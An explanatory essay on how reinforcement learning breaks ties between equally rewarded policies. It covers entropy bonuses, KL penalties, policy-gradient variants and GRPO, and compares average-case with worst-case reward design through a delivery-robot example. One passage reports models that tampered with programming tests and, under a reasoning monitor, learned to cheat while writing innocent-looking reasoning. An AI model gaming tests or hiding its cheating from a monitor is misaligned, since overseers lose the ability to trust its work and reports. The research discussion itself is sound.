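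Abel and colleagues provide a linear program that finds a reward under which every listed policy beats every unlisted one, or reports that no such reward exists. The program compares the listed policies only with unlisted policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because an agent can improve any policy to an optimal one by changing one state at a time, and if it starts with an unlisted policy, it must reach one of the compared policies before it reaches the list. The program is efficient relative to the length of the list, but the list may be enormous.

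The calculation also assumes that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a closely related problem, finding a reward that ranks given pairs of policies correctly, is NP-hard if every reward must be 0 or 1. A designer who uses only pass-or-fail rewards may therefore find it harder to tell whether a suitable reward exists.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the XOR problem by using two rewards and setting a minimum for each. In the lunchbox example, the first reward could give 1 per egg sandwich, with a minimum of 1, and the second could give −1 per egg sandwich, with a minimum of −1. Together, these minimums require exactly one egg sandwich. Miura proves that requirements of this kind can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same pattern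 of visits as an unacceptable one. The designer needs at most one requirement per unacceptable policy.

However, these requirements apply to averages. A robot that tosses a coin for each box makes one egg sandwich on average, so it meets both minimums, but half the time it makes two sandwiches of the same kind. To prevent this, the designer would have to restrict the robot to deterministic policies or check each pair of boxes separately.

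### Differences that the reward doesn't measure

Miura's condition about patterns of visits implies that designers cannot break some ties by changing the reward values. If two policies visit each state and take each action there equally often, after discounting, they have the same return under every reward that depends only on the state and action.

When an agent has memory, a reward based only on the current step may be unable to break a harmful tie. Suppose a designer wants one egg sandwich and one cheese sandwich packed in two boxes, in either order. One robot tosses a coin once to choose the order. Another tosses a coin once to choose between two egg sandwiches and two cheese sandwiches, so it never packs what the designer wants. Both robots put egg in each box half the time, so any reward based only on the current box and sandwich gives them the same expected return. To give the first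 robot a higher return, the designer has to make the reward depend on the pair of sandwiches.

Practical rewards usually reach the same limit much sooner, because they depend on only a few measurements. No tie-breaker or margin based on the doorstep sensor can distinguish between the delivery robot's routes, so its designer needs another measurement.

A new measurement may catch only part of the bad behaviour. Xu describes a follow-up to the experiment in which models learned to tamper with programming tests. Researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor reading its written reasoning flagged an attempt to cheat. The model then passed the tests honestly more often, but it also learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and the monitor almost never caught this cheating.

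The penalty separated honest work from cheating that the monitor could recognise, but not from cheating that it missed.

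## Which tied policy does training select?

Tied policies earn the same return, so something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. This can be an extra term in the objective, the update formula, the policy's starting point, or chance. Two designers who use the same doorstep reward with different training methods can therefore get robots that take different routes.

In research on bilevel problems, the formal counterpart to this idea is a "selection map", which pairs each choice by the leader with one particular solution to the follower's problem, such as the point that gradient descent approaches from a given start. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work by Arbel and Mairal on these maps in *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization*. For some common training methods, a short calculation gives the selection rule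 exactly.

### An entropy bonus counts routes

The entropy of a policy in a state measures how random its choice of action is there. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and log k if it takes each of k actions equally often. Designers often add a bonus of α times the entropy at every step, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. Xu gives the standard equations for the best policy under this bonus:

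V(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

The sum runs over the actions a, and Q now includes future bonuses as well as future rewards. For any α above 0, exactly one such policy exists, so the bonus removes the tie.

Suppose that each action has a certain result, the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, and there is no discount. Then Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus V of the next state. The probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its actions. When we multiply these together, V for each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. This leaves

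P(route) = exp((total reward of the route − V(s₀))/α)

where s₀ is the starting state. Routes with the same total reward are therefore equally likely. A route that earns g less is exp(−g/α) times as likely, and this factor goes to zero as α shrinks. If ten routes are optimal and nine of them break a vase, the agent ends up breaking the vase nine times in ten.

How small α has to be depends on how many worse routes there are. Suppose a thousand other routes each earn 0.1 less than the ten best. The agent then takes one of the ten best routes only 2.6% of the time at α = 0.1, compared with 99.5% at α = 0.01.

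The number of routes depends on the robot's action set. If the delivery robot has separate commands for the left and right panes of the glass door, it breaks the glass half the time instead of a third of the time. For a language model, the routes are sequences of tokens. If the model can word a padded explanation in a million ways and an equally rewarded short explanation in only one, the padded explanation is a million times as likely.

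With a discount, the values along the way no longer cancel, so a route's probability depends on where the routes branch. Suppose the first move leads either to a single safe route or to a room with nine onward routes that all break the vase, and all ten routes earn the same return. The nine options in the room add α log 9 to its value, which the discount reduces to γα log 9. Entering the room is then 9^γ times as likely as taking the safe route. The vase breaks with probability 0.90 without a discount, 0.88 when γ is 0.9, and 0.75 when γ is 0.5.

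### A penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps old ratios

Training for a language model usually starts from a model that can already write. To preserve that ability, designers often penalise the trained model for moving away from this reference policy, π_ref. If y is a complete answer, the objective is

J(π) = average of R(y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus differ only by a constant if the reference policy gives every answer the same probability. In that case, they select the same policy.

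GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use a standard result to analyse which answers survive training. The objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π‖G), where

G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore G itself. If two answers have the same reward, their exponential factors are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

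Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.06 and answer B with probability 0.02. Both are correct and earn a reward of 1, and all other answers earn 0.

| β | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.920 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.048 | 0.809 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.098 | 0.609 |
| 0.2 | 0.696 | 0.232 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
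| Approaching 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

A is three times as likely as B in every row. In the limit, the trained model behaves like the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out.

If A is an honest solution and B is a shortcut, the shortcut's frequency rises from 2% to 25% even though training never favours it over the honest solution. Designers should therefore measure how often the shortcut appears among the reference model's correct answers, because its share of all answers is misleadingly small.

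The ratio is stable only if the tie is exact, or close to exact relative to β. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers end up equally likely when the less likely one earns an extra

β · log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))

In this example, B needs an extra 0.11 in reward at β = 0.1, but only 0.0011 at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, that answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A weak penalty can therefore make one answer nearly certain because of a tiny misspecification in the reward, although exactly tied answers keep their original probability ratio.

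*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that such a penalty prevents "mode collapse", in which a model settles on very few of its possible answers. The proof shows only that the best policy gives every action some probability if the reference policy does. That probability can be too small to matter in practice.

### Language models often lose more than the formula predicts

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the effect of equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of β values and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty. In most of these runs, that number was 1, which the original model already preferred.

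The direction of the effect fits the formula, but its size doesn't. Unless the original model gave 1 almost every time, the best policy under the penalty would still produce a noticeable share of 2s, so training must have stopped at some other policy.

One possible reason is that a neural network can't represent every distribution over answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the filtered reference model may be one of those it can't represent. Training then has to select among the policies the network can represent, and a small β gives correctness far more weight than closeness to the reference.

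Suppose a broad policy is correct 95% of the time and has a divergence of 2.5 from the reference, while a narrow policy that repeats a few safe answers is correct 99% of the time and has a divergence of 5. The narrow policy scores higher when β is below 0.016, because its 0.04 gain in accuracy then exceeds its additional divergence penalty of 2.5β. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. Answers A and B can also tie when compared individually even if the reachable policies that produce them don't.

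*ARMOR* (2026) offers some evidence that models lose alternatives in this way. It measures the divergence in both directions during training. KL(π‖π_ref), the penalised quantity, fell sharply as the penalty grew stronger. KL(π_ref‖π), which is large when the trained model has almost stopped giving some of the reference model's answers, fell much more slowly. A very strong penalty brought the two closer but also suppressed useful exploration.

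The loss of alternatives can also show up in ordinary tests. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training on verifiable answers often improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. This pattern is consistent with the model relying more heavily on one method, but it doesn't show that the abandoned methods had tied with that one.

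GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the penalty still leaves exactly equally rewarded answers in their old proportions under the best policy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which groups answers by solution strategy, argues that different strategies seldom earn exactly equal rewards in practice. It finds that the reversed penalty and a symmetric alternative are both vulnerable to excessive rewards.

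The loss of variety can be modest. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers. GRPO, a common method, reduced a measure of variety in meaning from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and variety in wording increased.

To preserve variety, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced both numbers about equally often. But more variety helps the designer only if the tied answers are acceptable. If the designer's reward is the same for the honest solution and the shortcut, this change raises the shortcut's frequency from 25% to 50%.

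### Training without a penalty

Some training on verifiable answers uses no penalty. Lambert's lecture slides on training language models from human feedback point out that the formula for G doesn't apply in that case. They add that a model trained on its own samples still tends to find solutions close to where it started. Which tied answer gains most depends on the update rule.

A one-step problem shows how. Give each action i a score zᵢ, and let its probability be

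pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

This conversion of scores into probabilities is called a softmax. Let J be the average reward, and let aᵢ = rᵢ − J be the advantage of action i, which is how much better it is than average. The ordinary policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on J, which works out as pᵢaᵢ. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the consequence for any two actions:

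rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If the actions tie, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a(pᵢ − pⱼ). As long as the agent still makes some mistakes, a is positive for the best actions. The more likely of the two then becomes even more likely relative to the other, because the agent tries it more often and so reinforces it more.

The natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its scores. For a softmax policy, this removes the factor pᵢ, so each score rises at the rate aᵢ. The logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ then changes at the rate aᵢ − aⱼ, which is zero at a tie, so the ratio stays the same.

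The difference is large in the example with answers A and B. Suppose a single wrong answer has the remaining probability, 0.92. Under the ordinary gradient, exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) stays constant throughout training, so we can calculate the probabilities exactly.

| Wrong answer | Ordinary gradient: A | Ordinary gradient: B | Natural gradient: A | Natural gradient: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
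| 0.50 | 0.441 | 0.059 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.858 | 0.042 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 | 0.975 | 0.015 | 0.742 | 0.248 |

When the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, A is about 65 times as likely as B under the ordinary gradient and still three times as likely under the natural gradient. Under the ordinary gradient, B's probability rises at first and then falls, so an early check could mislead designers about where it will end up.

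Sinha and colleagues say that the likelier outcome's lead grows exponentially. At an exact tie, this growth slows down because the advantage of both outcomes shrinks to zero as mistakes disappear. They also say that their equation holds with or without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, but that is true only of the reward's part of the update. A penalty adds its own term, which can shrink the lead.

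The ordinary gradient can also favour a slightly worse action for a while. If A earned only 0.9, its probability would still grow faster than B's at first, because A is three times as likely and its advantage is nearly as large. Exact gradient ascent would eventually reverse this, once wrong answers were rare enough for A to earn less than the average, but a designer who stopped training before then would get mostly A.

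The natural gradient doesn't always preserve the ratio between actions when a task has several steps, because two actions that tie for a fully trained agent may not tie for an untrained one. Suppose action 1 earns 1 immediately, while action 2 leads to a second choice, where one option earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The agent starts by choosing at random both times, so action 2 initially earns only 0.5 on average. Action 1 therefore becomes more likely while the agent is learning the second choice, and the agent ends up taking it two-thirds of the time. This preserves the 2:1 ratio between the two successful routes, which began with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. If the longer route is the careful one, the agent's early mistakes on it permanently reduce how often the agent takes it.

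Other update rules lead to different outcomes. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* calculates the advantage differently, so that each action can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement. According to the post, a simple agent trained this way doesn't collapse onto an action worth 100 when the alternative is worth 10, even if it initially chooses the first action 99% of the time. Avoiding collapse in this way means giving up some reward.

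### When every sampled answer scores the same

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, whether all are wrong or all are right, each numerator is zero and the group gives no signal, as happened in the experiment with access rules. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) For example, a group with one honest solution and seven shortcuts gives no signal if all eight pass the test.

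With groups of eight, less than 1% of groups are uninformative when the model is right half the time, but 92% are when it is right 99% of the time. So as the model improves, the reward has less influence on how it divides its answers between A and B. A KL penalty still affects this split, and so do updates for other prompts, because all prompts share the same network.

The split may therefore depend heavily on what happens early in training, when luck matters most. With the reference model's probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, about 34% of groups of eight contain A but not B, and about 10% contain B but not A. Each of these groups reinforces only the answer it contains. A few lucky groups can give B an early lead, but A is more likely to get one. If an answer becomes so rare that the model never samples it, it has little chance of recovering.

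Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarded regions. The agent concentrated on a single region, even though training included an entropy bonus. Their remedy divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. In a group with six correct A answers and two correct B answers, A's reward becomes 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and B's becomes 1/0.25, or 4. The rarer answer's reward is now above average, so training pushes the two answers back towards equal frequency.

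This change reduced the distance from the intended distribution by about 90% on the two-dimensional grid and by about 29% on a four-dimensional one. But someone has to decide what counts as an outcome. The vase breaks nine times in ten if each of the ten routes past it is a separate outcome, but only half the time if the outcomes are just "broken" and "intact".

### A theorem about high-entropy policies

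Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) prove in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* that one actor-critic method stays near a particular optimal policy without any entropy bonus. The critic estimates the value of each action, and the actor updates the policy by adding these estimates to its scores for the actions. In a small environment with a separate score for every state and action, this update follows the natural gradient.

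The theorem compares the trained policy with the one that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in every state, which is different from choosing uniformly among optimal routes. If the first move leads either to one safe route or to a room with nine routes that break the vase, an agent choosing uniformly among actions breaks it half the time, while an agent choosing uniformly among routes breaks it nine times in ten.

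The result relies on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- The expected reward and the expected next state are linear functions of the features that describe the current state and action.
- The policy is a softmax of linear scores, and all the weights start at zero, so the agent begins by choosing at random.
- At least one optimal policy can get from any state to any other.

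With suitable step sizes, the following bound holds with high probability at every stage of training:

KL(uniform optimal policy‖current policy) ≤ log k + 1/(1 − γ)²

Here k is the number of actions, and the divergence is an average over the states that the uniform optimal policy visits. The method also reaches a nearly optimal policy from a single uninterrupted run through the environment, although the proof's bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε¹⁶, where ε is the permitted shortfall in return.

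The bound is useful for showing that the agent keeps exploring enough to learn, which was its original purpose, but it is a very weak prediction of how the agent breaks ties. With two actions and γ = 0.9, it allows a divergence of about 100.7. Even if the two actions tied in every state, one of them could have a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁸ without violating the bound. Hu and colleagues describe this kind of bias as weak, since the method needn't converge to the policy it stays near.

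Which tied policy training selects also depends on the initial policy. The theorem assumes that the agent starts by choosing at random, in which case the natural gradient tends to keep tied actions fairly balanced. A language model starts with strong preferences, which the same update would tend to preserve.

### How a tiny error can decide a tie

So far, the reward has been exactly what the designer wrote. In practice, it often contains small errors, such as those from a slightly biased sensor or quirks in a learned reward model. By Xu's tie-breaker result, even the smallest error can act as an accidental tie-breaker and switch a perfect maximiser from one tied action to another.

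Randomising doesn't remove the jump. Suppose a robot chooses with equal probability among all optimal routes, and the doorstep sensor gives a reward of 10.000001 for a parcel that arrives through the glass door. Route C is now the only optimal route, so its probability jumps from 1/3 to 1. The designer's expected utility falls from 5.33 to 0, while the robot's return changes by a millionth. With m tied actions, a tiny error can move (m − 1)/m of the probability to a single action. It can't make a clearly worse route optimal, though, so it can only shift probability among routes that were already tied or nearly tied.

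An entropy bonus makes the policy change gradually instead. Suppose two reward functions never differ by more than δ in any state or for any action. Xu proves that in each state, the probabilities under the two best policies differ by at most

δ / (2α(1 − γ))

This limit applies to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions. If α is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, the limit is 0.005 in a one-step task. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5, which gives hardly any protection.

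The weight of the bonus therefore has to be large compared with the likely errors. If the sensor overstates the glass route's reward by 0.001, the robot takes that route 36% of the time at α = 0.01 and more than 99.9% of the time at α = 0.0001. The shares stay equal as α approaches zero only if the tie is exact. But a large α also makes the agent take inferior actions more often. At α = 0.1, an action that is worse by 0.1 is still 37% as likely as the best action.

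Continuity makes the robot's behaviour more predictable, but not better. A robot with a well-chosen entropy bonus consistently breaks the glass on about a third of its deliveries.

Xu looked for this sensitivity in a large model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and trained with three reward models, which covered safety, human values and general tasks. Two versions used the same data in the same proportions, but one had a slightly modified safety reward model. Their scores differed noticeably on various safety and human-values tests unlike the training data. For a third version, Xu kept the original reward models but removed about 200 prompts that people had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. This also changed the results considerably.

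These experiments show that small changes in training can matter, but not that ties were the reason. Xu didn't measure whether the competing behaviours had nearly equal returns, and describes only one model for each condition. Xu notes that random sampling and noisy updates can make separate training runs differ. Without repeated runs under identical conditions, it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the modified reward.

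### The same tie under different rules

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between one safe route and a room with nine routes that break the vase. All ten routes earn the same return, but the probability of a broken vase depends almost entirely on the details of training.

| What determines the choice | Probability that the vase breaks |
|---|---|
| Very small entropy bonus, no discount | 0.90 |
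| Very small entropy bonus, γ = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Uniform choice among optimal actions | 0.50 |
| Very small KL penalty, with a reference policy that breaks the vase in 1% of its successful runs | 0.01 |
| Exact maximisation, with a tiny reward error in favour of one harmful route | 1.00 |

These figures are the same whether the designer values the vase at ten dollars or ten million. The designer's utility affects the result only if the designer builds it into something that influences training, such as the starting model or the set of available actions. The KL penalty gives a good result here because the reference policy was already careful. A model trained on human writing may be somewhat careful too, since people tend to avoid breaking things, but it will also have learned people's shortcuts.

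If the reference model succeeds often enough, a designer can collect its successful attempts before training and count how many are harmful. With an exact tie and a KL penalty, the harmful share is a reasonable first estimate of what training will produce, and the designer could use it as a weight when calculating an average value. If training uses the ordinary policy gradient without a penalty, the more common behaviour is likely to become even more common, so even a modest majority of harmful successes is a warning sign.

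## How does designing for the average compare with designing for the worst?

A designer who can estimate how often training produces each tied policy can choose the reward with the highest average value:

maximise over R in 𝓡: [ sum over π in Π(R) of β_R(π) · U(π) ]

Here β_R(π) is the probability that the agent ends up with policy π when the reward is R. The probabilities add up to 1 over the optimal set, and an integral replaces the sum if that set is infinite. Each reward has its own optimal set, so a designer needs separate probabilities for each reward.

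Mallozzi and Morgan introduced this problem in 1996 for games with a leader and a follower. Salas and Svensson (2020), in *Existence of solutions for deterministic bilevel games under a general Bayesian approach*, call the probabilities the leader's "belief" and point out that optimism and pessimism are special cases. An optimist puts all the probability on the best tied reply, and a pessimist puts it all on the worst.

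Designing for the average can lead to a different choice from designing for either the best case or the worst case. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), a leader picks a number x between 0 and 10 and wants the follower's reply, y, to be as small as possible. The follower is indifferent among a range of replies that depends on x.

| Leader's choice | Lowest cost | Average cost, equal weights | Highest cost |
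|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x = 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| x = 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An optimistic leader chooses 8, a pessimistic one chooses 0, and one who averages chooses 10. Leung and Cao (2002) likewise found that in games where the follower cooperates partially, the leader's best strategy may be neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic one.

*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) calls the weight on the optimistic value in such models a "probability of cooperation". In the textbook's example, x = 10 is the best choice for any probability of cooperation between 1/4 and 3/4, so a leader with only a rough estimate could still choose well.

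### Equal weights depend on the list

A designer who knows nothing about how training breaks ties may want to give every tied policy the same weight. Salas and Svensson call this the "neutral" belief, though it is neutral only relative to a particular list of policies.

The doorstep reward's average depends on how the designer lists the routes, even though the robot and its training stay the same. Counting the two panes of glass as separate routes lowered the average, and splitting the garden path raises it. If the designer lists walking on the left, middle and right of the path as three routes, the average becomes (10 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 0) / 5 = 7.2, which is now above the monitored route's 7. With a hundred versions of the path, the average is 9.86. With one path and a hundred ways of breaking the door, it is 0.16.

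The designer could merge policies that have the same effects, but would have to decide which effects count. Someone who cares only about glass and flowers would consider the two sides of the path equivalent, but someone who has just sown grass along one side would not.

The number of policies sometimes affects what the agent does. For example, a designer who uses an entropy bonus should count the tied sequences of actions available to the robot, not the routes on the designer's own list.

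Another apparently neutral method is to imagine that tiny random errors in the reward break the tie, and to weight each policy by how often it would come out best. Suppose a robot can go straight to its goal or enter a hallway and then choose between two doors. All three routes earn the same total reward, with no discounting. If the reward for each of the four actions has an independent error, drawn uniformly from the same small range around zero, the robot enters the hallway about 64% of the time, because it can then choose the door with the more favourable error. The figure would be 67% if the three routes were weighted equally, and 50% if the two first moves were.

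*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that this kind of bias can arise in a common method. The method carries an expert's behaviour over to a new environment when many reward functions could explain that behaviour. It gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. More of these functions can favour one policy than another, so equal weights on rewards can produce unequal weights on policies.

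Their correction limits the values and advantages that a reward function produces, rather than the rewards themselves. Every deterministic policy then has equal weight in the original environment, although they note that this may fail in a different one. The result still depends on how the designer describes the actions. If a robot has two commands that both turn it left, policies that turn left count twice.

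Averaging has a computational advantage. Lazzati and Metelli show that the policy with the smallest average shortfall across the possible rewards is the best policy for the average reward, because return is linear in the reward. The corresponding worst-case problem is generally hard to solve. Averaging over tied policies is similarly convenient if utility is linear in the pattern of visits, because the average value of a reward is then the utility of the average pattern.

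### When the average jumps

Equal weights cause another problem when the tied policies form a continuous range. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* gives an example in which the tied replies fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, x), where the leader chooses x between 0 and 1. For any x above 0, the average horizontal position is 2/3, because the triangle is taller towards the right. At x = 0, the triangle collapses into a line and the average suddenly drops to 1/2.

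A leader who wants the reply to be far to the right, and who loses x by choosing x, would therefore average 2/3 − x for any positive x but only 1/2 at zero. Every positive choice is worse than a slightly smaller positive one, so no best choice exists. The pessimistic problem can also lack a best choice.

Salas and Svensson prove that, under some standard conditions, a single leader has a best choice if the probabilities change continuously with that choice. In reward design, a fixed entropy bonus provides this continuity, but the average must then include the inferior policies the agent sometimes follows.

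Marklund and colleagues break ties with a fixed numbering rather than probabilities. They select the tied distribution of outcomes that comes earliest in one list, and then the earliest policy in a second list that produces it. Splitting a policy into several versions with identical outcomes does not change the outcomes selected, because all the versions share one entry in the first list.

Choosing whichever tied policy comes first in a list is convenient for a proof that needs the agent's choice to be well defined, but it gives a designer no evidence about training. The doorstep reward would be worth 10 if the intact garden came first and 0 if the broken glass did.

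### Where the delivery robot's designs break even

Weights based on a known selection rule don't have the counting problem. Suppose the robot starts from a reference policy, and 80% of that policy's successful deliveries use route A, 10% use route B and 10% use route C. If training keeps these proportions, the doorstep reward is worth

0.8 · 10 + 0.1 · 6 + 0.1 · 0 = 8.6

This is better than the monitored route's 7. It makes no difference whether the designer lists one pane of glass or two, because the weights come from how often the robot breaks the door.

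How large does the probability of route A have to be? Call it p, and suppose that routes B and C share the remainder equally. If route C has utility c, the doorstep reward is worth

10p + (6 + c)(1 − p)/2

This equals 7 when p = (8 − c)/(14 − c). If broken glass has a utility of c = 0, the two designs are equally good at p = 4/7. The threshold rises quickly as the damage gets worse.

| Utility of route C | Probability of A at break-even | Probability of C at break-even |
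|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 0.214 |
| −100 | 0.947 | 0.026 |
| −1,000 | 0.994 | 0.003 |
| −1,000,000 | 0.999994 | 0.000003 |

With the original weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a utility of −100 for route C lowers the average from 8.6 to −1.4. For large losses, the highest tolerable probability of route C is roughly three divided by the size of the loss. A designer who averages will therefore make the same choice as a pessimist when the possible damage is severe, unless good evidence shows that route C is extremely unlikely.

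That evidence is only as reliable as the designer's model of training. For example, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model that usually settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers. A designer who relied on the formula for a KL penalty would have got the weights badly wrong.

If the designer puts a share η of the probability on the wrong policies, the average is wrong by at most η times the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values. Yu (2026) calls this gap the "ambiguity premium" in *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems*.

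For the original doorstep reward, the premium is 10 and the average beats the monitored route by 1.6, so the designer can misplace up to 16% of the probability without choosing the wrong reward. If route C instead has a utility of −100 and the designer estimates the probabilities as 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the average is 8.82, which beats the monitored route by more than before. But the premium is now 110, so misplacing 1.7% of the probability could reverse the decision.

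Yu also shows that the premium can remain large when there is no exact tie. Suppose the follower has a unique best reply, and its loss from any other reply is at least μ times the square of the distance from the best one. If the leader's payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the follower accepts any loss up to ε, the premium is at most

2L · √(ε/μ)

Because of the square root, making the follower 100 times more precise reduces this limit only tenfold. The designer can also reduce it by sharpening the follower's preference, which raises μ, or by making its own payoff less sensitive to the follower's reply, which lowers L.

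### Compromises between the average and the worst

One compromise is to average only the worst outcomes. Masiha and colleagues use the superquantile, the mean of the worst fraction δ of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when δ is 1 and approaches the worst outcome with nonzero probability as δ approaches 0.

With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a utility of 0 for broken glass, the doorstep reward has the following values:

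| Fraction counted | Mean utility |
|---|---|
| All outcomes | 8.6 |
| Worst half | 7.2 |
| Worst fifth | 3 |
| Worst tenth | 0 |

A designer who considers the mean of the worst half of outcomes still prefers the doorstep reward to the monitored route, but one who considers the mean of the worst fifth doesn't. This measure also reflects rare disasters that an overall average can hide. If route A has a probability of 0.999 and a utility of 10, and route C has a probability of 0.001 and a utility of −1,000, the overall average is 8.99, but the mean of the worst 1% is −91.

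The superquantile still needs weights, so it has the same counting problem as the average. With equal weights on routes A, B and C, the worst half has a mean of 2. If the designer lists the two panes separately, the mean falls to 0.

Masiha and colleagues actually introduced the measure as a way to approximate the true worst case. They draw replies at random, with probabilities that fall steeply as the follower's cost rises, and then average the worst fraction for the leader. Under their conditions, the error is at most a constant multiple of

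δ^(1/k) + √λ/δ

Here λ controls how often the method draws replies that are slightly worse for the follower, and k is the number of dimensions of the tied set. If the constant is 1 and λ is negligible, an error of 0.1 requires δ = 0.1 when k = 1 but δ = 10⁻¹⁰ when k = 10. Masiha and colleagues show that the computation needed to find the exact worst case also grows exponentially with k in the hardest cases. A designer with a large tied set will probably have to settle for a moderate δ, and so for a milder measure than the worst case.

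Dworczak and Pavan's *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (2022) studies how to disclose information and uses a different compromise. The sender first finds all the policies with the best worst-case value, then chooses the one with the highest expected value. The probabilities affect only the second step, so errors in them can't weaken the worst-case guarantee.

The disadvantage of this rule is that a tiny improvement in the guarantee outweighs any improvement in the average. Suppose three rewards guarantee 7, 7 and 6.9, and have averages of 7, 8 and 9.5. The rule chooses the second. A designer who can accept any guarantee above 6.5 could instead choose the reward with the highest average among those that meet that minimum, which is the third.

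Yu proposes plotting each design's optimistic value against its ambiguity premium. The designer discards a design only if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. This shows which designs look good only because of a favourable assumption, but it can also keep a design that is worse than another however ties are broken. For example, a reward that always yields 7 has a premium of 0, so it is kept alongside one that yields between 8 and 10. Comparing designs on their optimistic and pessimistic values instead would eliminate the first reward.

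### Repeated runs and reversible losses

The average is most useful when a designer expects many independent results and cares about their sum. Suppose a company trains 1,000 delivery robots separately, each with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three routes. Their total utility will be about 8,600, with a standard deviation of about 98, so it will almost certainly exceed the 7,000 the monitored route would provide.

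If the company instead trains one robot and copies it 1,000 times, and the training run settles on a single route, all the robots take that route and the total is 10,000, 6,000 or 0. The expected total is still 8,600, but there is a 20% chance of doing worse than the monitored route. Most language models resemble this case, since one trained model serves many users.

More runs also make it more likely that at least one goes badly. If route C has a probability of 0.001, 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and 5,000 runs have a 99% chance. This doesn't matter much if the only harm is one broken door. But if a single failure would end the whole project, the company can't offset it with successes elsewhere, and average utility per run is the wrong thing to maximise.

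Being able to undo a mistake favours designing for the average. Suppose a test reliably detects whether a robot takes route C, and the designer retrains any robot that does. With the same probabilities, the accepted robots have an average utility of 8.6/0.9, or about 9.56, and the designer needs about 0.11 extra training runs per accepted robot. The doorstep reward is then better than the monitored route as long as each extra training run reduces utility by less than 23 units. This result holds whether broken glass would have reduced utility by 10 or 10 million, because no accepted robot breaks any.

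This relies on the test catching every bad robot. If broken glass has a utility of −1,000,000 and the test misses one bad robot in a thousand, about one accepted robot in 9,000 breaks the door. The average utility then falls to about −101, before subtracting anything for retraining.

### Could the agent have a reason to choose badly?

AI safety researchers often assume the worst, but for different reasons. Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people conflate these reasons and make mistakes as a result. The distinction matters for ties because some of these reasons don't depend on how likely the worst tied policy is.

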